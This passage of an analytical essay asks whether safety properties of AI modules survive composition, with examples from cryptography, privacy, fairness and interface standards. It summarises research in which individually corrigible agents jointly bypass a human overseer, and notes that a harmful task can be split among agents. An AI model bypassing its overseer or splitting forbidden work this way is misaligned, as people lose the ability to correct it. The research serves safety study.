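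The shop has an advantage over chip engineers because it can store every message that passes between its modules. It can then replay a failed conversation with one module at a time swapped for an earlier version. A language model's output varies, so one clean replay is weak evidence that the swap removed the error. If the error appears in one replay out of 20, the shop needs about 60 clean replays to be 95 percent confident that a swap removed it. Testing six modules this way takes 360 replays, or two hours at 20 seconds each. If swapping either the retriever or the model removes the error, the fault lies in how the two work together, and the shop can fix it by changing either one.

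The shop can act before it has that answer. It can restore the previous combination as soon as a check fails and run the 360 replays the next day. Zheng and colleagues follow the same order when they remove the suspect group of GPUs, restart training on healthy ones, and then look for the defective GPU.

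## Which safety properties carry over from the parts to the whole

A developer could skip some of these test stages if a proof showed that connecting modules can't spoil the property under test. Such proofs exist for some properties, but for others researchers have found small systems that lack the property even though every part has it. A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part does. Certifying every component is therefore enough to certify the system only when the property is compositional.

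### Limits on what each part does

An invariant is a statement that is true at every moment of every possible run. "The payment tool never pays more than $200 on one request" is an invariant if it holds for every input the tool could receive. Connecting the tool to a language model affects only which inputs arrive. This may rule out some of the tool's possible runs, but it adds none, so the invariant still holds.

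McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* describes the same idea with traces, which are records of single runs. A property of this kind is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has it if all the system's traces are in the set. Removing traces from a system that has the property therefore preserves it.

The argument needs two conditions. First, the proof has to cover every input that can arrive in the new system. If it covers only some, the evaluator has to use assume-guarantee reasoning to show that the others never occur. Second, no other module may change the things that the invariant refers to. If the reviewing agent can edit the tool's limit, the proof about the tool no longer holds.

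An invariant also applies only to its own part. Suppose the shop has one tool for card refunds and another for store credit, and each pays at most $200 per order. Both invariants still hold when the shop connects the tools, but a customer can now receive $400 for one order. The evaluator may use the sum of the two limits as the shop's limit, but not either limit alone.

### Privacy losses that add up

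Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that the results would look almost the same without that person's data.

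Suppose the shop asks customers whether they have ever made a false refund claim. Each customer secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again, saying yes on heads and no on tails. Customers who have made a false claim say yes with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If another module asks the same question and the customers flip new coins, the probabilities of answering yes twice are 9/16 and 1/16. The ratio is now 9, so ε doubles to about 2.2.

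In general, procedures with losses ε₁ to εₙ have a joint loss of at most ε₁ + ... + εₙ, because independent probabilities multiply and so the exponents add. This bound holds even if a module chooses its question after seeing earlier answers. But the guarantee weakens as procedures are added. After ten rounds of the coin survey, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is too high to protect anyone. Privacy at a fixed level is therefore not compositional, but an evaluator can calculate the level for the whole from the levels of the parts.

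The modules must use independent randomness. If one module publishes the number of false claims plus a random number, and another publishes that same random number, each may be private alone, but anyone who sees both can subtract to get the exact count. Somebody also has to track the total privacy loss across all modules that use the same people's data, which is difficult if the modules belong to companies that don't know of each other.

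### Cryptography that works in any surroundings

Suppose suppliers send a shop encrypted bids for a contract, and the lowest bid wins. With some kinds of encryption, anyone can turn an encrypted number into an encryption of that number minus one without learning either number. A rival can intercept an encrypted bid of $9,000 and submit one for $8,999. The encryption hides the bids, so it would pass a test of secrecy alone, but the auction built on it is unfair.

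Universally composable security, which the cryptographer Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, rules out surprises of this kind. The designers first describe an ideal version of the task. For the auction, this might be a trusted person who collects the bids privately and opens them all at the deadline. The designers then prove that every attack on the real protocol can be matched by an attack on the ideal version, so that any program with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of telling the two versions apart. This must hold even if the program supplies the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout.

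The composition theorem follows from the phrase "any program". Suppose the designers prove that a large system is secure with the ideal version inside it, then substitute the real protocol. If the substitution made a noticeable difference, the rest of the system would be a program that can tell the two versions apart, and the protocol's security proof has already ruled out every such program. If the designers substitute several protocols, the negligible probabilities add up.

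This works only if the protocol doesn't share secret keys with other parts in ways the proof didn't cover. The standard is also so demanding that two parties can't even exchange sealed commitments that meet it without some trusted set-up, such as a random string that nobody chose. For most AI modules, the greater obstacle is defining the ideal version. Designers can describe a perfect auctioneer in a paragraph, but nobody has an exact description of a perfect customer-service reply to compare a language model with.

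### Secrets that leak once systems are connected

Noninterference means that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. If a machine's outputs depend only on its inputs, an evaluator can test for this by deleting the secret inputs from a sequence and checking whether a public user sees the same outputs. The lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) use a machine with two bits and two users, Heidi, whose inputs are secret, and Lucy, a public user. Heidi sends a command that changes nothing, then Lucy and Heidi each send one that flips bits. Suppose each flip changes both bits, and Lucy can read the second bit, which starts at 1. Lucy sees 1, 0, 1 as the commands run. Without Heidi's commands she would see only 0, so the machine does not satisfy noninterference.

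Many systems can respond to the same input in several ways, so this comparison doesn't work for them. A broader property, deducibility security, requires that whatever a public user sees is consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether such properties survive composition. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a US Air Force report that McCullough co-wrote, give an example in which connecting two secure systems creates a leak:

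1. System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. It then publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it has handled.
2. A is secure alone. A public user who sees "odd" can't tell whether any secret message came in, because A may have sent an extra message of its own and so changed the count.
3. System B works in the same way, except that it receives "stop" as an input instead of choosing when to output it.
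4. Engineers connect the two, so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B.

Both systems now count every message that passes between them. If they exchange four messages and nothing arrives from outside, both output "even". If A also receives one secret message from outside, A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even". A public user who sees the difference knows somebody sent a secret message. The extra messages no longer hide each system's inputs, because the other system counts them too.

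Brackin and colleagues prove that a stronger property, restrictiveness, does carry over to the whole. It requires, among other things, that a public input have the same effect whether or not a secret input came just before it. System B fails this requirement because a secret message just before "stop" changes its answer. Restrictiveness applies only to systems that accept any input at any time. For the deterministic machines in the original definition of noninterference, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same, so the odd-even problem doesn't arise. It can arise for language models, whose outputs vary for the same input.

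McLean explains why secrecy differs from an invariant. Whether a system keeps a secret depends on its whole set of possible runs, so it can't be determined from any single run. For example, a system that outputs 0 or 1 at random, whatever the secret bit is, doesn't reveal that bit. Removing every run in which the output differs from the secret preserves every invariant, because all the remaining runs were possible before, but the output now reveals the secret. Connecting a part to others can remove runs in this way.

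Whether the connections between parts create feedback also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is compositional when there is no feedback, meaning that no part's output returns to it, directly or through other parts. They also gave a method of connecting parts that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. McLean found that a property called separability holds under feedback without special precautions, but it suits only systems in which public events can't affect secret ones.

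The problem also affects practical software tools. Jif and SPARK Examiner, for example, enforce a version of noninterference that disregards what a program reveals by getting stuck. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs that meet this standard can form an insecure system when they run side by side.

The shop's language model may query the retriever, read the passages and then query it again. This is a feedback loop, so the theorem for systems without feedback doesn't cover it. Strict noninterference may also be the wrong goal. If staff keep private notes on suspected fraud, the shop wants those notes to affect refunds but not to be quoted in replies.

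### Fair classifiers in an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study a definition of fairness in which similar people must have similar chances. For each task, a distance D(u, v) expresses how different two people u and v are in the ways that matter for that task. A classifier that says yes to them with probabilities p_u and p_v is fair if, for every pair of people,

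|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

They consider a web page with room for one advertisement, where a job advertiser competes with a seller of household goods. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana and Ben are equally qualified, so their distance for the job is zero. The job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. The household seller bids for Ana with probability 0.5 and for Ben with probability 0.1, which is fair because Ana is much more interested in household goods. The household seller wins whenever both advertisers bid.

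| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the household seller doesn't bid | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the job advertiser bids | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Both advertisers are fair, but Ana is much less likely than Ben to see the job. Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't solve the problem in general. For any such rule and any two tasks with nontrivial distances, some fair classifiers become unfair when they compete.

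They fix this by choosing one task at random before anyone bids and running only that task's classifier. If each task has an even chance, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. The platform can do this without changing either classifier or coordinating their training, but it shows fewer advertisements. Ben's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.82 to 0.45.

Unfairness can also arise when the parts all do the same task. Suppose two colleges each admit one student with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, and the students' distance is 0.1. Each college is fair, but the students' chances of getting into at least one are 0.36 and 0.19, so the gap grows to 0.17. Dwork and Ilvento show that if a fair system already gives everyone at least an even chance, adding another fair college that does the same keeps the system fair. The shop could have the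 same problem if customers can try again after a refusal, because they care whether any attempt succeeds.

The difficulty remains even when we compare averages for large groups. Suppose the household seller outbids the job advertiser for new mothers. The job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisements and bids more for all women. The average for women recovers, but most of the extra advertisements go to women without young children, and new mothers still see few. The job advertiser may be unable to detect this, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

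Dwork and Ilvento also show that careful design can combine seemingly unfair parts into a fair system. A fairness test on one module, whether passed or failed, therefore doesn't establish whether the whole system is fair.

### Two capabilities and a rule that joins them

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) models what AI agents can do as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, certain capabilities together produce others. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if no sequence of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability.

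To check this, a program computes the closure of the set, which is everything the rules can eventually produce from it. The program starts with the given capabilities, applies every rule whose requirements are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Spera illustrates this with a travel agent that begins with two capabilities: understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile.

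| Round | What the rules add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searching for flights, searching for hotels, checking visas |
| 2 | Finding the best price |
| 3 | Booking the flight, booking the hotel |
| 4 | Issuing the itinerary, quoting insurance, recommending activities |
| 5 | Offering a discounted bundle |

The bundle comes last because its rule requires the flight, the hotel and the insurance together.

The central theorem needs only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f. One agent has u1 and another has u2.

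1. The closure of {u1} is {u1}, because the rule also requires u2. The first agent is safe.
2. The closure of {u2} is {u2}, because the rule also requires u1. The second agent is safe.
3. The closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}. Together, the agents reach the forbidden capability.

In the shop, u1 might be the power to create order records, which one agent needs to send replacements. The other agent has u2, the power to refund any order on record. Together they can refund an order that no customer ever placed. Accountants have long guarded against this by giving the two powers to different people, but that protection disappears if the two can act together. More generally, somebody could divide a harmful task among parts so that each receives only a share that looks harmless.

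The failure requires a rule with at least two requirements. If every rule needed only one capability, two agents together could reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone, and safety would be compositional. Spera found rules with several requirements in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-use tasks. An automatic procedure identified many of these rules, and one team processed both collections. The figure suggests that such rules are common, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

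The theorem is less novel than the paper's title suggests. Spera acknowledges that logicians have known the mathematics for decades, and that security researchers have long studied attackers who gain new powers by combining old ones. Component certificates can still be useful despite the theorem. If each certificate lists an agent's capabilities, and the developer has a complete list of rules, a program can merge the capability lists and compute the closure without running the agents.

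That calculation is fast. The program counts the missing requirements for each rule and lowers the count when one of them appears. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k requirements each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four requirements, that is about 21,000 steps. If the set is unsafe, the developer can repeat the calculation, leaving out one capability at a time, to see which ones to withdraw.

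The hard part is listing all the rules. Developers can write down which tools accept which inputs, but they have no full list of what a language model can do with two pieces of information. A missing rule makes an unsafe set look safe, much as a fault missing from a chipmaker's list lets a bad die pass.

The model also leaves out modules that protect the system. In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, because a smaller set can't produce anything the larger set couldn't. But removing the shop's safety filter makes its system more dangerous. A developer could account for this by treating "send an unfiltered reply" as a capability that appears when the filter is gone, but someone would have to think of adding it.

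### Agents that defer to a human when they are alone

An AI agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. The off-switch game is a simple mathematical model of when an agent would choose to allow this. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model from one agent to several.

In the version with one agent, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the agent has only a belief about it, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The human sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

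e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A small β means that the human nearly always chooses correctly, while a very large β means that the human is almost guessing. Agrawal and colleagues prove that waiting is at least as good as the other two choices exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent therefore defers when it is uncertain enough and trusts the human's judgement enough. If σ² and β are both 1, the limit on the mean is 0.5, so an agent with a mean of 0.4 waits, while one with a mean of 0.6 acts because it expects to lose more from the human's mistakes than it would gain from the human's knowledge.

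The proof for a positive mean compares waiting with acting. The difference arises only when the human refuses, so the gain from waiting is the average of −u/(e^(u/β) + 1) over the agent's belief. Rewriting the fraction as

e^(−u/(2β)) × u / (e^(u/(2β)) + e^(−u/(2β)))

separates it into two factors. Multiplying a bell curve by the first factor moves its centre from μ to μ − σ²/(2β), apart from a positive constant. The second factor takes opposite values at u and −u, so its average is zero exactly when the new centre is zero. The gain is therefore zero at μ = σ²/(2β), positive below that and negative above it. For a negative mean, the same argument compares waiting with switching off.

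With two agents, the outcome also depends on the value of both actions together. Suppose that this is the sum u1 + u2, and consider what the first agent should do in each case:

1. If the second agent switches off, the first is in the original game, so it waits.
2. If the second agent acts, all three of the first agent's choices gain the expected value of u2. The human's choice doesn't change either, because it depends only on the difference between u2 and u1 + u2, which is u1. Waiting is still best.
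3. If the second agent waits too, the human chooses among 0, u1, u2 and u1 + u2. The probabilities for these four options are the products of the probabilities for two separate decisions, one about each action. Again, the second agent adds the same amount to all three choices, so waiting is still best.

The same holds for the second agent, so neither can gain if it stops waiting. When values add, therefore, agents that each defer on their own also defer when combined. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions, and it extends to any number of agents.

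This result can fail when the values of the agents' actions don't add. If two actions together are worth u1 + u2 + 0.15, the first agent's action contributes u1 + 0.15 when the second agent also acts. An agent with a mean of 0.4 then has an effective mean of 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it prefers acting to waiting. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even a small departure from it can break the result. But the departure changes the decisions only of agents near the limit. With a mean of 0.2, the same agent would have an effective mean of 0.35 and would still wait when the other acts. A certificate that recorded an agent's distance from the limit would therefore be more useful than one that recorded only a pass.

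In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign and report to the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the budget split makes the joint value 0.4u1 + 0.6u2. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. The variances and β are all 1. The table gives each agent's expected value under its own beliefs.

| Choice | Either agent, if the other scraps its campaign | Agent 1, if agent 2 launches | Agent 2, if agent 1 launches |
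|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Each agent would wait if the other scrapped its campaign, so both pass the individual test. But if either launches, the other does better by launching too, because waiting would let the manager run only the rival campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If both waited, they would expect 0.39 and 0.40, more than if both launched, but agent 1 could get 0.41 by launching. The only stable outcome is therefore that both launch, bypassing the manager.

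An earlier version of the paper contains a less one-sided case, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues set the payoffs at 6 each if both systems wait and 3 each if both act, and both outcomes are stable. They count this group as incorrigible too, because their definition of corrigibility requires every agent to prefer waiting in every stable outcome. An evaluator might reasonably treat the two cases differently, since a rule or a message could lead the two countries to the better outcome but couldn't, by itself, make waiting stable for the advertising agents.

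In the model, agents decide simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. Real agents may differ in all these ways, and it isn't clear whether these differences would help. The model's agents also defer only because they expect to gain by it, whereas the shop's $200 limit doesn't depend on what the language model expects.

### Properties, conditions and verdicts

In the table, "can fail" means that at least one failing combination exists. Only experiments on working systems can establish whether failures are common.

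| Property of each part | Condition for the whole to have it | Verdict without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant on the part's own behaviour | The proof covers every input that arrives, and no other part can change what the invariant mentions | Can fail |
| Differential privacy | The parts use independent randomness, and someone adds up the losses | Can fail, and even with the condition the guarantee weakens |
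| Universally composable security | The proof accounts for any secrets that the parts share | Can fail |
| Noninterference | The machines are deterministic, or there is no feedback, or each part meets a stronger property such as restrictiveness | Can fail |
| Individual fairness | For competing tasks, the system picks the task at random before classifying | Can fail |
| No route to a forbidden capability | Every rule has a single requirement, or the developer checks the closure of the combined set | Can fail |
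| Deference to a human | The values of the agents' actions add up | Can fail |

One counterexample is enough to add a "can fail" entry, and Spera's has only three capabilities. A positive entry requires an exact definition of the property, a description of how the parts may connect, and a proof for all parts that fit both. Many properties that AI evaluators care about lack even the exact definition. "Refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in this test set" is exact, but it doesn't cover the requests that another module will write, and a proof would need a definition of refusal that does.

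Researchers are closer to another result on deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of goals and proves that an assistant with those goals is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. A proof that any two such assistants still leave each other's off switches working would add a positive entry to the table, while a single counterexample would add a negative one.

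## What interface standards check and what they miss

Any proof about a composed system needs an exact description of how the parts connect. Interface standards, the published rules for the signals or messages that parts exchange, supply some of that description. Chipmakers and AI developers both have such standards and test products against them. How much a pass is worth depends on which of five checks the standard includes, which form a ladder:

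1. **Format:** the message arrives intact and has the right fields.
2. **Order:** the message comes at a point where the rules allow it.
3. **Meaning:** the sender and the receiver interpret the data in the same way.
4. **Shared resources:** the parts can use the same power, records or wires without getting in each other's way.
5. **Goal:** the exchange helps the system do what its owner wants.

A checker can usually settle the first two from the messages alone. Checking meaning requires information about how both parts use the data. Checking shared resources requires information about what the other parts are doing, and checking the goal often requires facts about the outside world.

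### The link between two chiplets

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for connecting chiplets, including those from different makers. Version 3.0 came out in August 2025 and doubled the bandwidth of its predecessor, according to Electronic Design's *What's New in UCIe 3.0?* Slides from the UCIe Consortium (2025) show three layers. The physical layer consists of the wires and the circuits that drive them. The die-to-die adapter above it handles transmission errors and manages the link's state. The protocol layer carries the chiplets' reads and writes, usually in the format of an older standard such as PCIe, which connects processors to other devices.

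Before any data can flow, the two dies train the link. They first exchange settings over a slow side channel and agree on a speed. They then test the main wires with known patterns and switch from broken wires to spares where the package has them. Finally, they raise the speed and adjust the timing until the receiver samples each bit near its middle. At the top speed of 64 billion bits per second per wire, a bit lasts about 16 trillionths of a second, so even a small timing drift matters. Version 3.0 therefore lets a link recalibrate while running.

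Some bits still arrive wrong. If the error rate is one bit in 10¹⁵, a link with 64 wires at top speed has an error about every four minutes. The adapter can attach a 16-bit checksum to each block of data. The receiving die recalculates the checksum and, if the two differ, requests the block again. A match shows that the data arrived as sent, but not that the data were correct. If a faulty processor core computes a wrong result, the adapter attaches a valid checksum to it, and the receiving die accepts it.

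Version 1.1 added features for compliance testing, as another set of UCIe Consortium slides (2025) shows. In such a test, engineers connect a new die to a reference die and check that the two can train and exchange data. Designers also run checks in simulation before they make the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, a verification software supplier describes forcing a link to recalibrate during heavy traffic and testing it with badly timed signals.

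The standard now covers more than signals. Electronic Design's *UCIe 3.0* explains that version 2.0 added a protocol for management messages between chiplets and a common architecture for testing and debugging them inside the package. ServeTheHome describes pins in version 3.0 that can quickly signal to chiplets that a server is losing power. Products take time to adopt new versions. As of August 2026, AMD (2026) lists some of its chips as supporting version 1.1.

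But UCIe doesn't cover what the chiplets do or how the package is designed, as BTW Media points out. Suppose two compliant chiplets each give off 100 watts under a heavy workload and share a cooler that can remove only 150. The link may work perfectly while both chiplets overheat. A warning pin can help them shut down in time, but the package designer has to choose a bigger cooler or limit the workload. The designer also has to look for faults like the defective connection that failed only when two modules differed in temperature.

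### Messages between a model and its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. The release of July 2026 was still the newest in late November. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a server declares each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the input fields and their types. The language model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool. The application then sends a request in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. The core of a refund request might look like this:

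`{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order": "40718265", "amount": 150}}`

The server must validate the inputs. It returns one kind of error if the tool does not exist or the request is malformed, and another if the request is well formed but contains an unacceptable value, such as a date in the past. The application should pass the second kind back to the model so that it can correct the value and retry. This is sensible for dates but risky for limits, because a model whose $300 request is rejected as too high might request $150 twice.

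MCP has few rules about the order of messages. Since July, no session has linked a request to earlier ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier to send with later calls. MCP doesn't require an approval to come before a refund, so the shop has to build that rule into the payment tool.

Authorisation has become stricter. The Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids an application from using credentials issued by one authorisation server with another. A tool server can also show each caller only the tools that caller may use. These rules control who may request a refund, but they do not check whether a particular refund is due.

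The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a conformance process. Before a change to observable behaviour becomes final, someone has to write a test for it and a file that matches every requirement to a check or a reason for leaving it out. According to the Model Context Protocol, the tests cover only behaviour that another program could detect, for example in messages, connections or exit codes. Its *SDK Tiers* requires top-tier software kits, which developers use to build servers and applications, to pass every applicable test, and second-tier kits to pass 80 percent. The tests don't check whether what a developer builds with a kit does the right thing, so a payment tool built with a kit that passes every test could still pay the wrong customer.

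### Messages between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects independent AI agents. A customer's agent could use it to ask the shop's agent for a refund. Google launched A2A in 2025, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the commercial reason for such protocols is that businesses no longer have to build each connection themselves.

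*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the first stable version of A2A, which the project froze in March 2026. Each agent publishes a card listing where to reach it and what skills it has. A message consists of parts, which may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Each piece of work is a task in one of nine states, such as "working" or "completed". The rules on order are strict. An agent must announce a task before reporting progress on it, and a client that tries to cancel a finished task gets an error.

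If an agent needs a credential or a person's approval in the middle of a task, the protocol has it change the task's state to "authorisation required" and explain why. Changing the state does not itself grant permission, and permission for one step does not extend to later messages. An agent's owner can also sign its card so that clients can detect tampering, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*.

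Some claims on a card are easy to test. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that does not declare support for push notifications must return an error when a client tries to set them up. Skills are harder to test because each is only a name with a description, tags and examples. An agent whose card lists "refunds" could approve every refund request. The project's own tests mainly check whether messages get through. A2A Project's *ITK*, for instance, sends one nested instruction along a chain of agents that run different versions of the software.

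| Check | UCIe 3.0 | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Training, lane repair, checksums | Field names and types | Field names and types |
| Order | A fixed training sequence; repeated blocks stay in order | Very little, since each request stands alone | Task states and the order of events |
| Meaning | Left to the chiplets | Descriptions in words, and optional limits on values | Names, descriptions, tags and examples of skills |
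| Shared resources | The link itself, and warnings about power | Access and rate limits on each server | Access to tasks |
| Goal | None | None | None |

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Two examples in MCP's documentation show how easily a format check can miss an error in meaning. In one, a weather tool returns the temperature as a number, and only the description mentions Celsius. In another on the same page, New York's temperature is 72°F. If a server returned that 72 through the first tool, the application would accept it as a valid number and report New York's temperature as 72°C.

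NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a mistake of this kind. The orbiter periodically fired small thrusters to slow its stabilisation wheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Software at Lockheed Martin, which built the craft, calculated these pushes and wrote them to a file for the navigators at JPL. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators took every push to be less than a quarter of its true size. They planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, but it probably came within 57 kilometres, and it could not have survived below about 80.

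NASA's investigation board found that the files also had format errors. Because of these errors, the navigators could not use the files, or the wrong numbers in them, for the first four months of the flight and relied on emails from the contractor instead. Engineers corrected the format in April 1999, and within a week the navigators saw signs that the figures were too small.

The case is good evidence for checking meaning at the interface, but not against testing parts. Unlike the lander's touchdown sensors, the software at Lockheed Martin broke its written specification, and engineers could have discovered this by working out one firing by hand. A unit label might not have helped. If programmers had printed "newton-seconds" at the top of the file because the specification called for it, the file would have met the labeling standard even though the numbers were in the wrong units. A label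 is useful only if the software carries it through the calculation, so that pounds can't turn into newtons without a conversion.

### Two telephone features and one call

Telephone engineers met a harder problem, in which parts conflicted even though they interpreted every message the same way. Suppose Ann subscribes to call waiting, which plays a tone if somebody rings while she is talking, and to call forwarding on busy, which sends such calls to her office. Each service works correctly by itself, but when a second call arrives, one has to hold it on her line while the other has to send it elsewhere. The services conflict over a shared resource, the incoming call, even though the signal that announces it is valid, comes at a permitted time and means the same to both.

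Engineers call this feature interaction. They can resolve the conflict with a priority rule, such as forwarding the call only if Ann ignores the tone, but they have to notice it first. A telephone exchange with 500 features has 124,750 pairs that could conflict.

Other pairs of features defeat a customer's goal without competing for a resource. Ann might block calls from her phone to an expensive number, then ring Ben, whose phone forwards calls to that same number. Her phone never dials the blocked number, Ben's forwards the call as he asked, and Ann is connected to the number she wanted to avoid.

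### One refund request on the ladder

The refund request shown earlier, for $150 on order 40718265, can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the broken kettle cost $150 and the shop has already refunded $40 for a missing lid.

The request passes the format check because the order number is text and the amount is a number. It also passes a check on the sequence of steps if the reviewing agent approved it first.

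It may do harm at the third check. The language model might write 150 as the total the customer should have received, while the payment tool reads it as a new payment. The customer then gets $190 for a $150 kettle. Both modules use dollars, so a currency label would not reveal the mistake. The total is also under the $200 limit on each order, so even the tool with the improved contract would pay.

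Suppose the shop corrects this, and the model requests $110. The shop has also added an agent that replaces broken goods, and this agent reacts to the same complaint, so the customer gets both the money and a new kettle. This is the telephone problem again, with the complaint in place of the incoming call.

If a rule prevents that too, the request can still fail at the last check because the kettle was never broken. The amount, approval and sender are all in order, but no field in the message can show whether the kettle was actually broken.

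### Putting more into the interface

Defenders of modular certification can reply that the messages carry too little information. An interface could also require the units of each number, the source of each statement, proof of permission and the sender's confidence. The orbiter's navigators lacked only the units, and the shop could have avoided the $190 refund with separate fields for the new payment and the total so far.

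Since July, MCP's schemas have accepted the full vocabulary of the current JSON Schema standard, so developers can already restrict a tool's inputs to a currency from a fixed list and an amount within a range. In A2A, signed cards establish a source. Neither protocol has a standard field for confidence, though both allow developers to add their own fields. A confidence score in such a field would be of little use until someone had compared it with how often the sender was right.

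MCP also has four optional labels for a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Applications must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. By March 2026, developers had proposed five further sets of labels, including ones for private data and untrusted content. MCP's maintainers acknowledged the limits of labelling single tools, writing that risk "is a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

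Labels can help an application notice such combinations. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and to keep the agent from mixing the two. The rule would suit an agent that summarises web pages. But the shop's system is meant to read messages from strangers and pay some of them, so it needs both kinds of tool. The shop would have to put a person or a strict checker between the red tools and the blue ones.

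There is more evidence on whether people use richer interfaces than on whether those interfaces prevent harm. The maintainers reported in March that many servers omitted the labels and that no MCP application let users filter tools by them. About 17 percent of users had adopted GitHub's read-only mode, the closest thing in production to such a filter. The most encouraging result on prevention still comes from Xiao and colleagues' contract checker, but the checker needs written rules, and people forget to write rules like the one that a customer should not get both a refund and a replacement.

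### Counting the failures a richer interface would catch

The disagreement is about what share of real integration failures a richer interface would have caught, which researchers could measure. They would choose the extra fields and rules in advance, collect failures from systems in use, and replay the recorded messages through the new interface. If it caught 120 of 200 failures, the true share would probably lie between 53 and 67 percent. They would also have to replay ordinary traffic to see how often the interface blocks legitimate requests, since it could prevent every wrongful refund by blocking all refunds.

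If the share were high, evaluators could rely on module certificates much more often, as long as the interface enforced its rules. If it were low, they would still have to rely mostly on tests of the whole system. The result depends heavily on how the researchers find the failures. Error logs contain many malformed messages, which standards already catch, but the $190 refund produces no error in the log. A fair sample would start from the losses, such as customer complaints and corrected payments, and trace them back to the messages.

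## Whether AI modules behave in a system as they did in their tests

An interface standard can check the messages between modules, but the content of those messages may also change how a module behaves. An arithmetic circuit that passed its die test adds the same way inside a package, unless heat or unsteady power disturbs it. A language model's output, however, depends on all the text it has received, and most of that text is absent when an evaluator tests the model alone.

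People often confuse the claim that composed behaviour occurs, as in the shop's $300 refund, with the claim that module tests fail to predict what connected modules will do. Suppose that connecting any model to a retriever exactly doubled its rate of harmful answers. Every such system would show composed behaviour, yet an evaluator could predict the rate exactly by doubling the one measured in the model's own test. One good example is enough to show that composed behaviour occurs, but showing that module tests fail to predict it takes results from many modules and systems. There is much less evidence of that kind.

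### One model against a team of the same model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single language model with a team of agents that all ran the same model. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave both the same 12 tasks, each of which set a business goal against an ethical limit.

Ten of the tasks were consultancy projects based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. In one, a bank wants 25 percent more profit from lending within 18 months. According to its data, its most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and minority communities who keep extending their loans. In the team, agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed each other, and one wrote the final proposal. The single model also received the list of roles and had to simulate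 the discussion by itself, so role-playing alone should not explain any difference.

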